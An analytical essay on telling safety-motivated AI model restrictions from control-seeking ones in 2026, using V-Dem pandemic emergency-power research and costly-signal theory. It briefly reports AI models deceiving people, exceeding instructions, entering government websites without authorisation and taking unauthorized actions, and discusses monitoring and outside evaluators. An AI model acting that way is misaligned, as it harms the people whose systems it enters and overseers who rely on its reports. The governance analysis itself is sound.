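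The main danger with Mythos Preview was misuse by strangers, but GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests because of its own conduct. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is dangerous to any organisation that gives it access to files and accounts, including the one that built it. Unreleased models have already caused harm outside the companies. Mills blames them for the attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

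If a company says it can't control a model, outsiders should expect it to limit its own use too. The company will still have to run the model to find out what is wrong with it, but an isolated test is very different from using the model for ordinary work. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 35% of safety-led companies would keep using such a model for ordinary work, compared with 98% of control-seeking ones. Learning that a company did so would raise the estimated probability that it is control-seeking from 5.3% to about 13%. For a hacking model, where the earlier ratio was 1.4, the same discovery would raise it only to about 7%.

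OpenAI gave up sales when it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which is some evidence of a safety motive. But cancelling a launch does not by itself limit what a company does with the model internally. It would be more informative to know whether OpenAI's researchers kept using the model in their daily work, which the cancellation does not show.

### Stopping, keeping and selling a narrower product

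The options the employees were arguing about would have very different effects on who holds power. If a company stops developing a model, nobody has it. The company keeps any lead its existing unreleased models provide, but loses ground to rivals that carry on. This is partly why Amodei rejects a general halt, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable". He insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

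Keeping a finished model internal creates the widest gap. As Howard warned, that gap can grow when the company uses each model to build the next. But the company has spent heavily on a model that brings in no direct revenue, and investors will probably object if that goes on for long.

Some of the people Mills spoke to or about favour a compromise in which the leading companies keep their strongest models in-house and offer outsiders products built on them for business, science or mathematics. Such products could spread much of the benefit. Outsiders have already gained from a model they can't use. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and readers can check and build on the proof without access to the model.

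A company that sold narrower products would still decide which abilities to exclude. It would probably leave out hacking and perhaps AI research, as Anthropic did to some extent with Fable 5, although these are among the abilities most useful for seizing power. A product that included strategic planning would do more to keep the rest of society able to defend itself than one limited to mathematics and office work.

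The compromise would also make motives harder to judge. Turning away paying customers counts in a company's favour because it is expensive. A company that can earn most of the revenue from narrow products gives up little by keeping the full model to itself, so its lost sales become weak evidence of its motives.

### Why a company's limits on itself count for more

When a control-seeking company shuts outsiders out of its model, it loses some revenue but gains more of the advantage it wants. When it stops its own staff from using the model, it gives up that advantage. A safety-led company also loses time by limiting its own use, but it gets a reduction in risk that it values.

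In the earlier illustration, 30% of safety-led restrictions and 2% of control-seeking ones included self-application. Finding it would cut the estimated probability of control-seeking from 5.3% to about 0.4%, a bigger change than any other feature produced. But those figures apply only if the limit deprives the company of the capability and outsiders can tell whether the company is complying. A control-seeking company could tolerate a short pause, or announce one it didn't intend to observe. If 15% of control-seeking companies would make such a promise, the estimate would fall only to 2.7%.

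Anthropic has set two limits of this kind, the training delay and the 14-day wait, and has briefly described a third. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had delayed full internal use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. That is the right kind of limit for a model that might misbehave, but the quoted passage doesn't include the model's name or the length of the delay, so it is hard to give this example much weight.

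### How much the training delay costs

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reached a much smaller figure. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay will push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although he thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. Amodei counted how late one training run would start, while Lifland estimated how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive, given that Anthropic's other research continues. That research may give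 the company better methods for the run by January than it had in November.

The reasons for the delay do little to distinguish a safety motive from a control motive. Anthropic wants to guard the weights better and improve the model's alignment, which includes how well it follows its users' intentions. Someone who planned to keep a powerful model for themselves would also want it to be obedient and hard to steal, and might well accept a six-week delay to get both.

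The announcement also did not visibly hurt the company. Its shares, which had begun trading only on 19 November, rose about 7% when the market opened after the essay appeared, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Shares can move for many reasons in a single morning, and a company seeking power would care more about its technical lead than its share price. Still, the rise makes it harder to argue that the delay was a commercial sacrifice.

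Nolan also reports a measure that is probably a greater sacrifice for Anthropic. The company has moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from teams that train and run its models, to indefinite work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. This slows capabilities work for as long as it lasts, and many employees would know if the claim were false. Some of these people will work on security, which a company seeking control would want anyway, but better safeguards against misuse are mainly useful to a company that intends to give the public access.

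### How much a 14-day wait gives up

Under the experimental rule, for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on improving future models' capabilities. The company can still use the model for other work, including safety research.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer grossly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that once AI begins to improve itself in earnest, Anthropic would go through six more generations of Claude before reaching the dangerous level. Six waits would total 84 days. Amodei himself proposes a future law with a wait of 60 to 90 days for each significantly more capable model, which an agency could lengthen.

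Lifland is more favorable to the idea. He estimates that if Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period when AI was rapidly speeding up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. He describes these longer-wait figures as highly uncertain, and they generously assume that the wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. By his estimates, the wait would delay automation more than the six-week training delay would, because it recurs with each model.

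Fourteen days could also matter more later than they do now. In Davidson's scenario, three years of progress happen in four months, so 14 days would be worth about four months of progress at recent rates. A company would then find the promise much harder to keep, so keeping it would be good evidence.

For now, the wait does little to reduce the company's lead over the public. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 105 days before the public got a model of that class. If a 14-day wait had begun on the day staff first used it, Anthropic would still have had 91 of those days for capabilities research.

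The pause in general release could widen the difference. After two weeks, Anthropic may use a new frontier model to build the next one, while the public waits, with no end date, until the company decides that its filters are good enough. Anthropic would have given up far more if it had kept each new model out of capabilities research until general release.

A sincere company could have good reasons not to go that far. RogerDearnaley, a commenter replying to StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, imagines a developer that sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds advanced AI quickly and a 60% chance if anyone else does. By its own estimate, stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome. Such a developer would ask for limits on everyone and impose only mild ones on itself, which is roughly what Anthropic has done. So the short wait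 isn't evidence of bad faith, though it makes the promise easy enough for an insincere company to offer too.

The promise also depends on terms that Anthropic will have to interpret. It must decide which models advance the frontier, when training has ended, and what counts as capabilities research. Companies often keep adjusting a model after its main training, and a tool that helps engineers find faults in a safety monitor may also help them find faults in a training run. Because the company calls the wait an experiment, it can drop the wait without breaking its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, similarly complains that the company's main safety policy rests on trust because Anthropic can change it at any time.

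### What outsiders can see of internal use

Customers and independent testers can find out what a released model does. If a company keeps a model to itself, outsiders mostly see side effects, such as a mathematical proof, an attack on another company's computers, a late launch or a leak to a journalist. These can reveal that a powerful model exists, but they reveal very little about how many people use it or what for.

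The training delay is especially hard to check from outside. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be about to use its computing power for their later training anyway. The announcement would look the same in either case. Jacob Young replied that someone would blow the whistle if such a public statement were a cover for racing ahead. The number of employees who spoke to Mills somewhat supports that reply, though a whistleblower would need to know the original training schedule.

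Outside evaluators could do better. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic has brought in METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture with "employee-like access" to its models. With the right records, they could compare the old schedule with the new one and see what the computers intended for the delayed run are doing instead. For the 14-day wait, they could check who used a new model in its first two weeks and sample what those people did with it. Everyone else would depend on what the evaluators were free to publish, which might be only a yes or no.

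Amodei would make some of this compulsory for every leading developer. He proposes that companies assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents attributed to the model. Embedded evaluators would check that safety controls work as the company describes. The government could block internal use as well as public releases, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. Lifland supports these proposals but expects disputed judgement calls under any process, because the science of assessing such risks is so immature.

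Amodei supports a regulator with power over internal use, which a company that wanted to monopolise its best model would have reason to fear. His support counts in Anthropic's favour, but only slightly, because the proposal binds nobody until it becomes law and would then restrain Anthropic's rivals too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but says that at other times it does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions.

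Lifland and Amodei disagree about which limit a law should impose. Amodei prefers to stop companies from training or deploying more capable models until their safeguards have caught up, because this rewards them for building safer technology. Lifland would cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. The cap looks easier to verify, since an inspector could measure how long the chips had run. Amodei's rule requires a judgement about whether the safeguards are good enough. The cap would also limit what a company could do with models it never released.

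## Pandemic emergency powers: procedural tests checked against outcomes

The outcomes of most of the AI restrictions of 2026 are not yet known, so nobody can check whether a missing end date or unpublished criteria were reliable warning signs. Emergency powers offer many more cases. When Covid-19 spread in early 2020, nearly every government restricted what people could do in response to a real hazard, and some also used the occasion to entrench themselves. The V-Dem Institute, a research centre at the University of Gothenburg that measures democracy worldwide, tried to separate acceptable measures from abuses by looking at how each government made and ran its restrictions.

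### What counted as a violation

*Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021) scored 144 countries on seven kinds of violation for the period from 11 March to 10 December 2020. It based these on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that 173 states have ratified. The treaty lets governments suspend some rights during an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but the measures must be temporary, must not discriminate and must go no further than the emergency requires. Governments may never suspend certain rights, such as freedom from torture.

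They counted a lockdown or school closure as a violation only if it was indefinite, disproportionate, discriminatory or abusively enforced. They left out postponed elections because it was not always clear how to hold a vote safely. These exclusions remove much of the confounding by indication, since a careful government facing a deadly virus would close schools too.

| Violation | Example | Countries | Nearest feature of an AI restriction |
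|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Bulgaria's measures against Roma communities | 24 | Scope that fits the hazard |
| Breach of rights that no emergency can suspend | Confinement in dog cages in the Philippines | 11 | None |
| Abusive enforcement | At least 21 deaths at the hands of Kenyan police enforcing curfews | 6 where it was widespread | None |
| No time limit | Emergency measures without an end date in Mexico and Russia | 51 | Exit condition |
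| Severe limits on the legislature | Zambia's indefinite adjournment of parliament | 29 | Outside review |
| Official disinformation | Denial of the disease by Tanzania's president | 39 | Disclosure |
| Major restrictions on the media | Belarus's detention of a journalist who questioned official statistics | 90 | Disclosure and outside review |

Nothing on the list corresponds to self-application or independent holders, which concern who keeps a capability.

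Trained research assistants answered 15 questions about each country in each of three periods. Each kind of violation received a score from 0 to 3 based on their answers, except a missing time limit, which could score no more than 2. Edgell and colleagues added up the scores and divided by the maximum of 20, so 0 meant no violations and 1 meant the worst possible record. This method treats very different failings as nearly equal, since a government could get two points for omitting an end date from a law and only three for the worst police violence.

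Only 14 countries had no recorded violations, and 95 scored at least 0.20, the equivalent of four points. Autocracies did worse on average. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2021* concluded that most democracies had acted responsibly, but that 9 had committed major violations and 23 moderate ones. The 51 countries that set no time limit on emergency measures included both democracies and autocracies, so the omission alone is weak evidence of a wish to hold on to power.

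No two kinds of violation had a correlation as high as 0.30, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. In this field, then, knowing that one kind of violation had occurred did little to help predict the others.

The low correlations between failings also limit how strongly any one of them can indicate motive. Suppose half of all governments were seeking power, and each of two failings occurred in 80% of those governments and 40% of the others, the rates used earlier for missing features. The correlation between the two failings would be only about 0.17, which fits the data. With rates of 90% and 10%, it would be 0.64. So unless power-seeking was rare, the list probably contains several modest clues to motive and at most one decisive one.

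AI companies may differ from governments because a few executives may decide on the criteria, the review and the end date in the same meeting, whereas a parliament, a police force and a health ministry can each fail separately.

### Whether the virus explained the violations

Edgell and colleagues found no significant link between a country's overall score for violations and its deaths in the previous quarter, although there was some sign of one for restrictions on the media. The overall result doesn't support the usual defence of governments accused of overreach, that the disease left them no choice. If that were true, countries with more deaths should have gone on to commit more violations.

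Countries with more violations did not report fewer deaths either, after the researchers adjusted for earlier deaths, the age and health of the population, health spending and the level of democracy before the pandemic. The result was similar for excess deaths (deaths above the usual number for the time of year), although only 63 countries had those figures. Countries that restricted the media did report fewer deaths, but probably because journalists there could not expose undercounting. Abusive enforcement was associated with more deaths. Police violence may have provoked people into breaking the rules, or governments may have turned to violence where people were already breaking them.

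Data from three quarters are too few to prove that the violations saved nobody, but they weaken the excuse that the violations were necessary. They don't show that governments wanted power, because a frightened or incompetent government can also impose useless measures. An equivalent check on AI companies would need a measure of the harm that each restriction prevented. No such measure exists, and prevented cyberattacks are much harder to count than deaths.

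### States of emergency and democratic decline

A state of emergency lets a leader bypass some of the usual limits on power. It is the closest political equivalent of narrowing access to AI, because it is often necessary but also useful to someone with ulterior motives. After a real coup attempt in Turkey in 2016, President Erdoğan used emergency decrees to jail more than 40,000 people, dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs and close 1,500 civil groups.

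Lührmann and Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2020) covers 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and finds that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Their 2019 article for Good Authority, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy*, describes the method. They combined two records of declared emergencies with V-Dem's ratings, which draw on more than 3,000 country experts. The ratings showed 54 cases in which a democracy declined substantially or broke down. When an emergency coincided with such a decline, democracy went on to collapse 86% of the time.

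The 75% increase applies to a risk that may be small. If a democracy without an emergency had a 5% chance of going into decline, one with an emergency would have a chance of about 9%, so most democracies that declared an emergency would still avoid decline. The increase is similar to the rise from 5% to 7.5% in the earlier invented example of an AI model of unknown danger.

The estimate may also reflect other causes. Lührmann and Rooney controlled for economic development and inequality, among other factors, but a violent uprising could both lead to an emergency and damage democracy by itself. A leader who is already dismantling the courts may also declare an emergency. The first edition of the study, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), described emergencies as a possible symptom of an ailing democracy that may also speed up its decline. It put the increase in risk at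 59% for the same number of countries and the same years, so the exact figure seems to depend on the researchers' choices of data or method.

A warning sign can be just as useful when it is a symptom rather than a cause, but a symptom adds little for someone who already knows about the uprising.

Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* comes closer to separating the hazard from the response. He examined consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018 and found that emergencies declared over natural disasters were not associated with democratic decline, while those declared over domestic, man-made events were. Leaders can more easily exaggerate or prolong a domestic threat than an earthquake, because everyone can see whether an earthquake has happened and when it is over. The comparison does not isolate motive, because domestic conflict can also weaken a democracy directly. Still, it suggests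 that a restriction is a poor warning sign of democratic decline when everyone can observe the hazard.

Peltz also found abuse less likely where a country had an independent high court, an opposition able to investigate the government, and well-designed emergency provisions. The closest AI equivalents are outside review and published rules.

Studies of declared emergencies can miss governments that never declare one. The Israel Democracy Institute describes a long series of presidential orders by India's government that together amounted to undeclared rule by decree. A company can likewise keep a model to itself without announcing a restriction.

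### The test nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have tested the most important question, whether the countries that committed more violations in 2020 became less democratic afterwards. Edgell and colleagues warned that violations "could signal autocratization", a move towards authoritarian rule, but their data stop in December 2020. It therefore remains unknown whether the procedural tests predict democratic decline, as they are meant to, even though the field has 144 cases and a detailed scoring system.

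Early in the pandemic, V-Dem's Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz (2020) judged that 48 countries were at high risk of democratic decline, 34 at medium risk and 47 not at risk. But their risk index combined a government's response to Covid-19 with the country's general risk of decline. Even if most of the 48 had declined, the forecast might have been right only because those countries were already likely to decline.

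Later developments were mildly reassuring. Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021) found in *Pandemic Backsliding* that violations tended to come early and then become less common. According to *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience*, 83 states had no violations or only minor ones in the second quarter of 2021, compared with 48 a year earlier, and the largest democratic declines of 2021, in Afghanistan, Myanmar and Tunisia, were not related to Covid. But fewer violations do not prove that democracy recovered, because a government can drop an abusive measure and keep the influence it gained, as Leicht expects of governments that restrict AI.

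Election dates provide a small test of exit conditions. *Democratic health in the corona pandemic* reports that between February 2020 and February 2022 authorities postponed 80 elections worldwide and held about twice as many on schedule. From January to August 2020, the only countries that postponed an election without agreeing on a new date were Ethiopia, which was partly democratic, and two autocracies. Setting a new date therefore separated the democracies from the worrying cases, but only three governments failed to set one, and observers already knew which countries were democracies.

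Findings from single-country studies vary. The review *COVID-19 and democracy* lists research that found the pandemic had deepened an existing expansion of executive power in El Salvador, Georgia, Hungary, India and Indonesia. Other work found no such deepening in the Czech Republic or Slovakia.

Cassani, Panaro and colleagues, in *Democratic backsliding and resilience in extraordinary times*, compared two countries where democracy seemed at risk. It held up in Italy but declined further in Poland. They argue that this was because the Polish government had weakened institutions for years before the pandemic and was willing to exploit the crisis. If they are right, an observer in March 2020 could have learned more from the government's record than from the details of its emergency measures. For an AI company, the equivalent record would be what it did with earlier restrictions, though OpenAI's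 conduct over GPT-2 was a poor guide to its conduct over GPT-3.

A proper test would compare countries that had the same level of democracy and the same trend before 2020, then check whether those with more violations had declined more by, say, 2024. It would have to leave out press freedom or handle it separately, because V-Dem counts it both as a pandemic violation and as part of democracy itself. Otherwise, a country with a censored press would score badly on both measures and make violations seem to predict decline.

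Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as decline. *Multiple Measurements, Elusive Agreement, and Unstable Outcomes* (Lueders and Lust, 2017) found that the main measures of regime change agree very little, so a procedural feature could seem to predict decline on one measure but not on another. The problem is worse for AI because nobody has proposed a scale for how much control a company has gained over others.

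### How far the comparison reaches

The V-Dem researchers had three advantages that anyone judging AI companies lacks, the first of which was law. An emergency decree is a legal text, so a researcher can check whether it has an end date, and the treaty gives the reason it should have one. Courts can also rule that a government has gone too far. El Salvador kept detaining people for breaking Covid rules after its supreme court had ruled this illegal, and defying a court is much clearer evidence than a missing review. The US order of June 2026 against Anthropic's models at least led to a lawsuit and questions from Congress, but a company that restricts its own model usually publishes only a blog post and a system card.

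The second advantage was that many governments faced the same virus at the same time. When one country suspended parliament while its neighbour's parliament met by video, the coders could see that the suspension had been unnecessary. AI companies restrict different models, a few times a year, and it is rarely clear that two of the models were equally dangerous. Even Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the closest match so far, differed enough to make the comparison disputable.

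Third, the hazard was public. Hospitals, universities and foreign governments all studied the virus, so nobody had to rely on a single government's account of it. An AI company often discovers the danger, measures it and decides on the response, so it is more like a leader who declares an emergency over a domestic threat. Peltz's results suggest that those are the emergencies to worry about. Early tests by a body such as AISI make an AI restriction somewhat more like an emergency declared over a natural disaster.

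Even with these advantages, the coders may have been influenced by their existing opinions of a government. A research assistant who has read for years about Hungary's decline may judge a vague Hungarian law more harshly than a vague Danish one. Countries that were more democratic in 2019 committed fewer violations (a correlation of −0.55), and part of that link could come from reputation. Edgell and colleagues tried to limit this bias by wording the questions narrowly and requiring a written justification and sources for every answer. In the first round, regional experts checked 37% of the countries. But for some of the media questions, the coders could not separate new restrictions from old ones and had to consider press freedom in general, which allowed a country's history to affect its pandemic score.

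Good results can also make people more forgiving of bad procedure. *When do citizens tolerate democratic violations?*, published in The Loop, describes an experiment in which 1,000 Hungarians rated a country as more democratic if infections fell or the economy improved, even when its government had broken important democratic rules. Similarly, someone who admires Anthropic's safety research might blame haste for its unpublished admission criteria, while a critic would see favouritism. Scorers could use descriptions with the company's name removed, but they would still recognise most of the cases so far.

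The results also depend on the choice of threshold. V-Dem found at least some violation in 130 of its 144 countries, or 90%. International IDEA's *Taking Stock of Global Democratic Trends Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* used its own monitor and found that 61% of countries had taken measures of concern by the end of November 2020. The two organisations studied largely the same events but asked somewhat different questions. Anyone who scores AI restrictions should therefore publish the evidence behind each score, as V-Dem did, so that others can apply a different standard.

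During the pandemic, an outsider who took compliance with procedure as proof of good intentions would often have trusted the wrong governments. Under the treaty, governments that suspend rights are supposed to notify the United Nations which rights they are suspending, why and for how long. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) followed 139 countries from March 2020 to June 2021 and found that states at high risk of backsliding were more likely to file such a notice. Most of North America and Western Europe filed none.

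Yet among high-risk states, those that filed were less likely to adopt abusive or discriminatory policies than those that did not. Perhaps governments that cared about their reputation were more willing both to file and to avoid such policies. Stating publicly what they were doing, and for how long, may also have made abuse harder. If so, it would be worth asking AI companies for the same kind of notice even if their motives are in doubt.

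## What separates the cases, and what can be imitated

V-Dem's researchers could ask the same questions of 144 governments. There are far fewer AI cases, but the same seven features apply to nearly all of them.

In the table, "Part" means a restriction had the feature incompletely, and a star marks a gap with a plausible safety reason. A question mark means there isn't enough public evidence to tell. Exit conditions and criteria count only if they are public, so a restriction gets a "No" if none were published. A company could have reviewers or limits on its own staff without announcing them, so silence about those gets a question mark. "Rivals" means the restricting body gave nobody independent access, but competitors had broadly comparable models. The last row gives the number of governments, out of 144, that committed the nearest matching violation.

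| Restriction | Scope fits hazard | Disclosure | Exit condition | Published criteria | Outside review | Self-application | Independent holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Part | Yes | Yes | Part | Part | No* | Rivals |
| GPT-3 service, 2020 | Part | Yes | Part | Part | Part | No* | No* |
| GPT-3 licence, 2020 | No | Part | No | No | ? | No | Microsoft |
| GPT-4 secrecy, 2023 | No | Yes | No | No | ? | No | No |
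| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No | Yes | Part | No | Part | No* | No* |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | ? | ? | Rivals |
| Fable 5's hidden limit, June 2026 | Part | Part | No | Part | ? | No | Rivals |
| US export order, June 2026 | No | Part | Part | No* | Part | No | Rivals |
| GPT-5.6 preview, June 2026 | Part | Yes | Part | No* | Part | No | Rivals |
| Anthropic's weight security | Yes | Part* | No* | No* | Part | ? | No* |
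| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No | ? | ? | No* |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Part | Yes | Part | No | ? | ? | Rivals |
| Anthropic's paused releases, November 2026 | Part | Yes | Part | No | Part | Part | ? |
| Pandemic measures, 2020 | 24 | 39 | 51 | Not scored | 29 | Not scored | Not scored |

These scores are judgements, and another reader could move several by a step. The gaps follow a clearer pattern, with all but one of the eleven question marks in the columns for outside review and self-application. No AI restriction gets a full "Yes" in either column. Only the GPT-3 licence created a holder outside the company, and that was OpenAI's main business partner. Even the GPT-2 restriction, the best run of the early ones, had no limit on OpenAI's own use and no reviewer with a veto. If an outsider treated those absences as signs of control-seeking, they would have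 to suspect every one of these AI restrictions.

### Restrictions of similar hazard

OpenAI's two decisions about GPT-3 make the cleanest comparison because both involved the same model and the same hazard. The public service partly met each of the four features: scope, exit condition, criteria and review. The exclusive licence had none of the first three, and OpenAI announced no review of it. In this pair, the features distinguished a restriction that fear of misuse could explain from one that it could not.

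The case they picked up, however, was an ordinary business deal. A poor score can show that safety does not explain a restriction, but not whether the motive was profit or power over others. Nobody has confirmed that any of the AI restrictions was control-seeking, so the table does not show how such a restriction would score.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4-Cyber were both restricted for their hacking ability. The restrictions differ most in scope and criteria, partly because Mythos is more dangerous. The US government's two interventions in June differed in scope and disclosure, although officials considered the models similarly capable. Neither intervention came with published criteria. When Anthropic made Fable 5's limit on AI development work visible, nothing else important about the limit changed, which showed that it had never needed to be secret.

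Scope differs in all three pairs of separate restrictions, more often than the exit condition does. Outsiders can also check scope without access to the company's internal information, provided they know roughly how dangerous the model is. The autumn cases are less comparable, because OpenAI held back a model that misbehaved, while Google was concerned about whether its model was robust enough for wider use.

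### Why an expensive gesture may prove little

A company that wants outsiders to believe in its good intentions has to do something that a company with bad intentions would not. Scholars of international relations call such an act a costly signal. CSET, a technology and security research centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions*. The paper defines costly signals as statements or actions that would harm the sender's political standing, reputation or finances if it broke its word, and describes four ways of creating them.

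Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, as OpenAI did when it promised to discuss GPT-2 again in six months. Sunk costs are incurred at the start, like the $100 million in free use that Anthropic promised Glasswing's members. Installment costs are incurred later, as when a company agrees to host outside evaluators year after year. Reducible costs are incurred up front but partly recovered through later conduct, as in CSET's example of investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret.

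The study also credits Anthropic with sending a costly signal by giving up revenue when it held back its first Claude chatbot until a competitor had released a similar product.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, give a reason to put less weight on lost revenue. They ask how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use a decisive advantage in AI to destroy their sovereignty. In their model, the leading country is either restrained or aggressive, and a rival must decide whether to attack before the advantage arrives. Both types want to prevent that attack, but the aggressive type wants to prevent it more because it expects to dominate everyone afterwards. It will therefore pay any sunk cost that the restrained type would.

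The same problem can arise with companies. Suppose, using invented figures, that public trust is worth 10 to a careful company because it brings customers and lighter regulation. It is worth 40 to a control-seeking company because it also keeps outsiders from interfering while the company builds a lead. Each company will adopt a feature if the trust gained is worth more than the burden of adopting it.

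The careful company might lose 2 by publishing its criteria and the control-seeking one 3, so both publish them. Each might lose 20 by cancelling a profitable launch. That is too much for the careful company, so only the control-seeking one cancels. Under binding outside review, the careful company might lose 5 in fees and delays, but the control-seeking one might lose 50 because the reviewer could order it to share the model, so only the careful company accepts the review.

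The useful features are therefore those that would make a control-seeking company give up more than trust is worth to it, but that a careful company could still accept. Giving up a lot of money can fail that test. This weakens the evidence from the sales that OpenAI and Anthropic gave up in 2026, but those sales still count as evidence because real companies also make such decisions without thinking about how they look. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* makes the related point that some signals are unintentional and that companies may see the sacrifices involved differently from governments. A company short of computing capacity, for instance, may lose very little by turning customers away.

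Giving up a technical lead is a different kind of sacrifice from giving up revenue. A company seeking power would miss the frontier researchers Anthropic moved to safety and security work more than it would miss a few months of subscriptions.

Patell and Guest also identify what they call the power shift problem. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to whoever holds a dominant AI system, so an aggressive state could keep its promises for years and then break them all at once. Companies in 2026 are far from having that much power. Courts can still fine them, customers can leave and staff can resign, so public promises should constrain them more than they would constrain a state that nobody could challenge.

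Even so, companies can survive breaking or withdrawing such promises. In 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which PC Gamer called its "defining safety promise", and still sold shares to the public later that year.

### Ranking the features

The table below ranks the features by how much a control-seeking company would give up by actually adopting them, from least to most. The last column describes what the company might offer instead.

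| Feature | What the real thing costs a control-seeking company | A cheap imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Some freedom to favour its allies | Rules vague enough to admit anyone it likes |
| Disclosure to those affected | The chance to weaken rivals unnoticed | A paragraph deep in a long document |
| Exit condition | A lead that ends at a known point | A test that the company marks itself |
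| Scope that fits the hazard | Exclusive use of the harmless abilities | A release that omits every ability useful for gaining power |
| Self-application | Part of its own lead | A limit on itself that nobody can check |
| Binding outside review | The final say over who gets access | A reviewer who can only advise |
| Independent holders | Exclusivity itself | Large customers whose accounts it can close |

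How much a company gives up by setting an exit condition depends heavily on timing. It loses nothing by promising to share a model once rivals have caught up, but it could lose a great deal by promising to share it on a fixed date in the middle of its lead. When Anthropic announced Glasswing's expansion in June 2026, it said that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced hacking tools for defence. That statement falls somewhere between the two promises. It set no date, but it gave critics a figure to compare with the roughly 200 organisations the company had admitted or was admitting.

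Scope is in the middle because the abilities that are safest to release are usually the least useful for gaining power. A company seeking control could sell translation and office work to everyone, keep hacking and strategic planning to itself, and still appear to have matched the restriction to the danger.

Self-application would rank higher if outsiders could see it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without performing the action behind it. A company gives up something valuable when it stops its own researchers from using a model. But it could announce that rule without enforcing it and give up almost nothing, and the announcement would look the same to outsiders.

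The training pauses in the late summer and autumn of 2026 show the difference. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models the week before it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. It did so after AI agents exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation, and would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The pause limited OpenAI itself, but OpenAI alone would decide when it was confident, and outsiders could not tell from the pause whether staff were still using GPT-6.1 Astra.

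Anthropic had paused some of its own training a few weeks earlier. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each reassigned team had to meet security exit criteria before returning to its previous work. Inside the company, a test for each team is harder to misrepresent than a general claim of confidence, because hundreds of employees would know whether their team had passed. Outsiders would still need someone to tell them the results. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies had asked METR to review the incidents behind the pauses, which gave at least one outside body a reason to investigate.

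A company seeking control would give up the most by accepting binding review and independent holders, because both take decisions away from it. Independent holders are the more permanent safeguard, because a company might persuade, outlast or replace a reviewer but cannot take back a copy of the weights that another organisation can run. Creating such a copy comes close to what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes later abuse very difficult or impossible instead of just expensive.

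That permanence also makes independent holders hard for a careful company to accept, because it cannot recall a copy from a holder who turns out to be careless. Binding review is much easier for a careful company to accept. For a highly dangerous model, binding review may therefore separate the two types better, even though independent holders would do more to prevent exclusive control.

Patell and Guest discuss an arrangement for states that could reduce this conflict. A country could keep many of its AI chips in a place it does not control and use them remotely. If the country broke its promises, the host could seize or destroy the chips. A company could also run its model in a data centre where an independent body could cut it off. The company would keep its customers, and the weights would stay in one place. But the company would depend on the host's good behaviour, and it might own enough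 chips elsewhere to ignore the threat of being cut off. Patell and Guest regard their proposal as speculative, and no AI company has announced anything like it.

Competition can create independent holders of a capability without anyone's consent. In the passage quoted by StanislavKrym, Amodei writes that the leading US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead even of Chinese models. If that remains true, nobody will keep an exclusive capability for long, whatever their intentions.

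### When copying does some good

Imitation makes a feature less useful as evidence, but it can spread good practice. Amodei wants competitors to copy Anthropic and calls the process a "Race to the Top". When someone accepts a job at the company because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the employers they turned down. He says other companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages.

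If every company set review dates for its restrictions, a review date would no longer help distinguish careful companies from control-seeking ones. But each company would still have to defend its restriction in public on a known day, and critics could prepare for it. Similarly, published criteria would let a rejected hospital challenge the decision, even if the company had published them only to look respectable.

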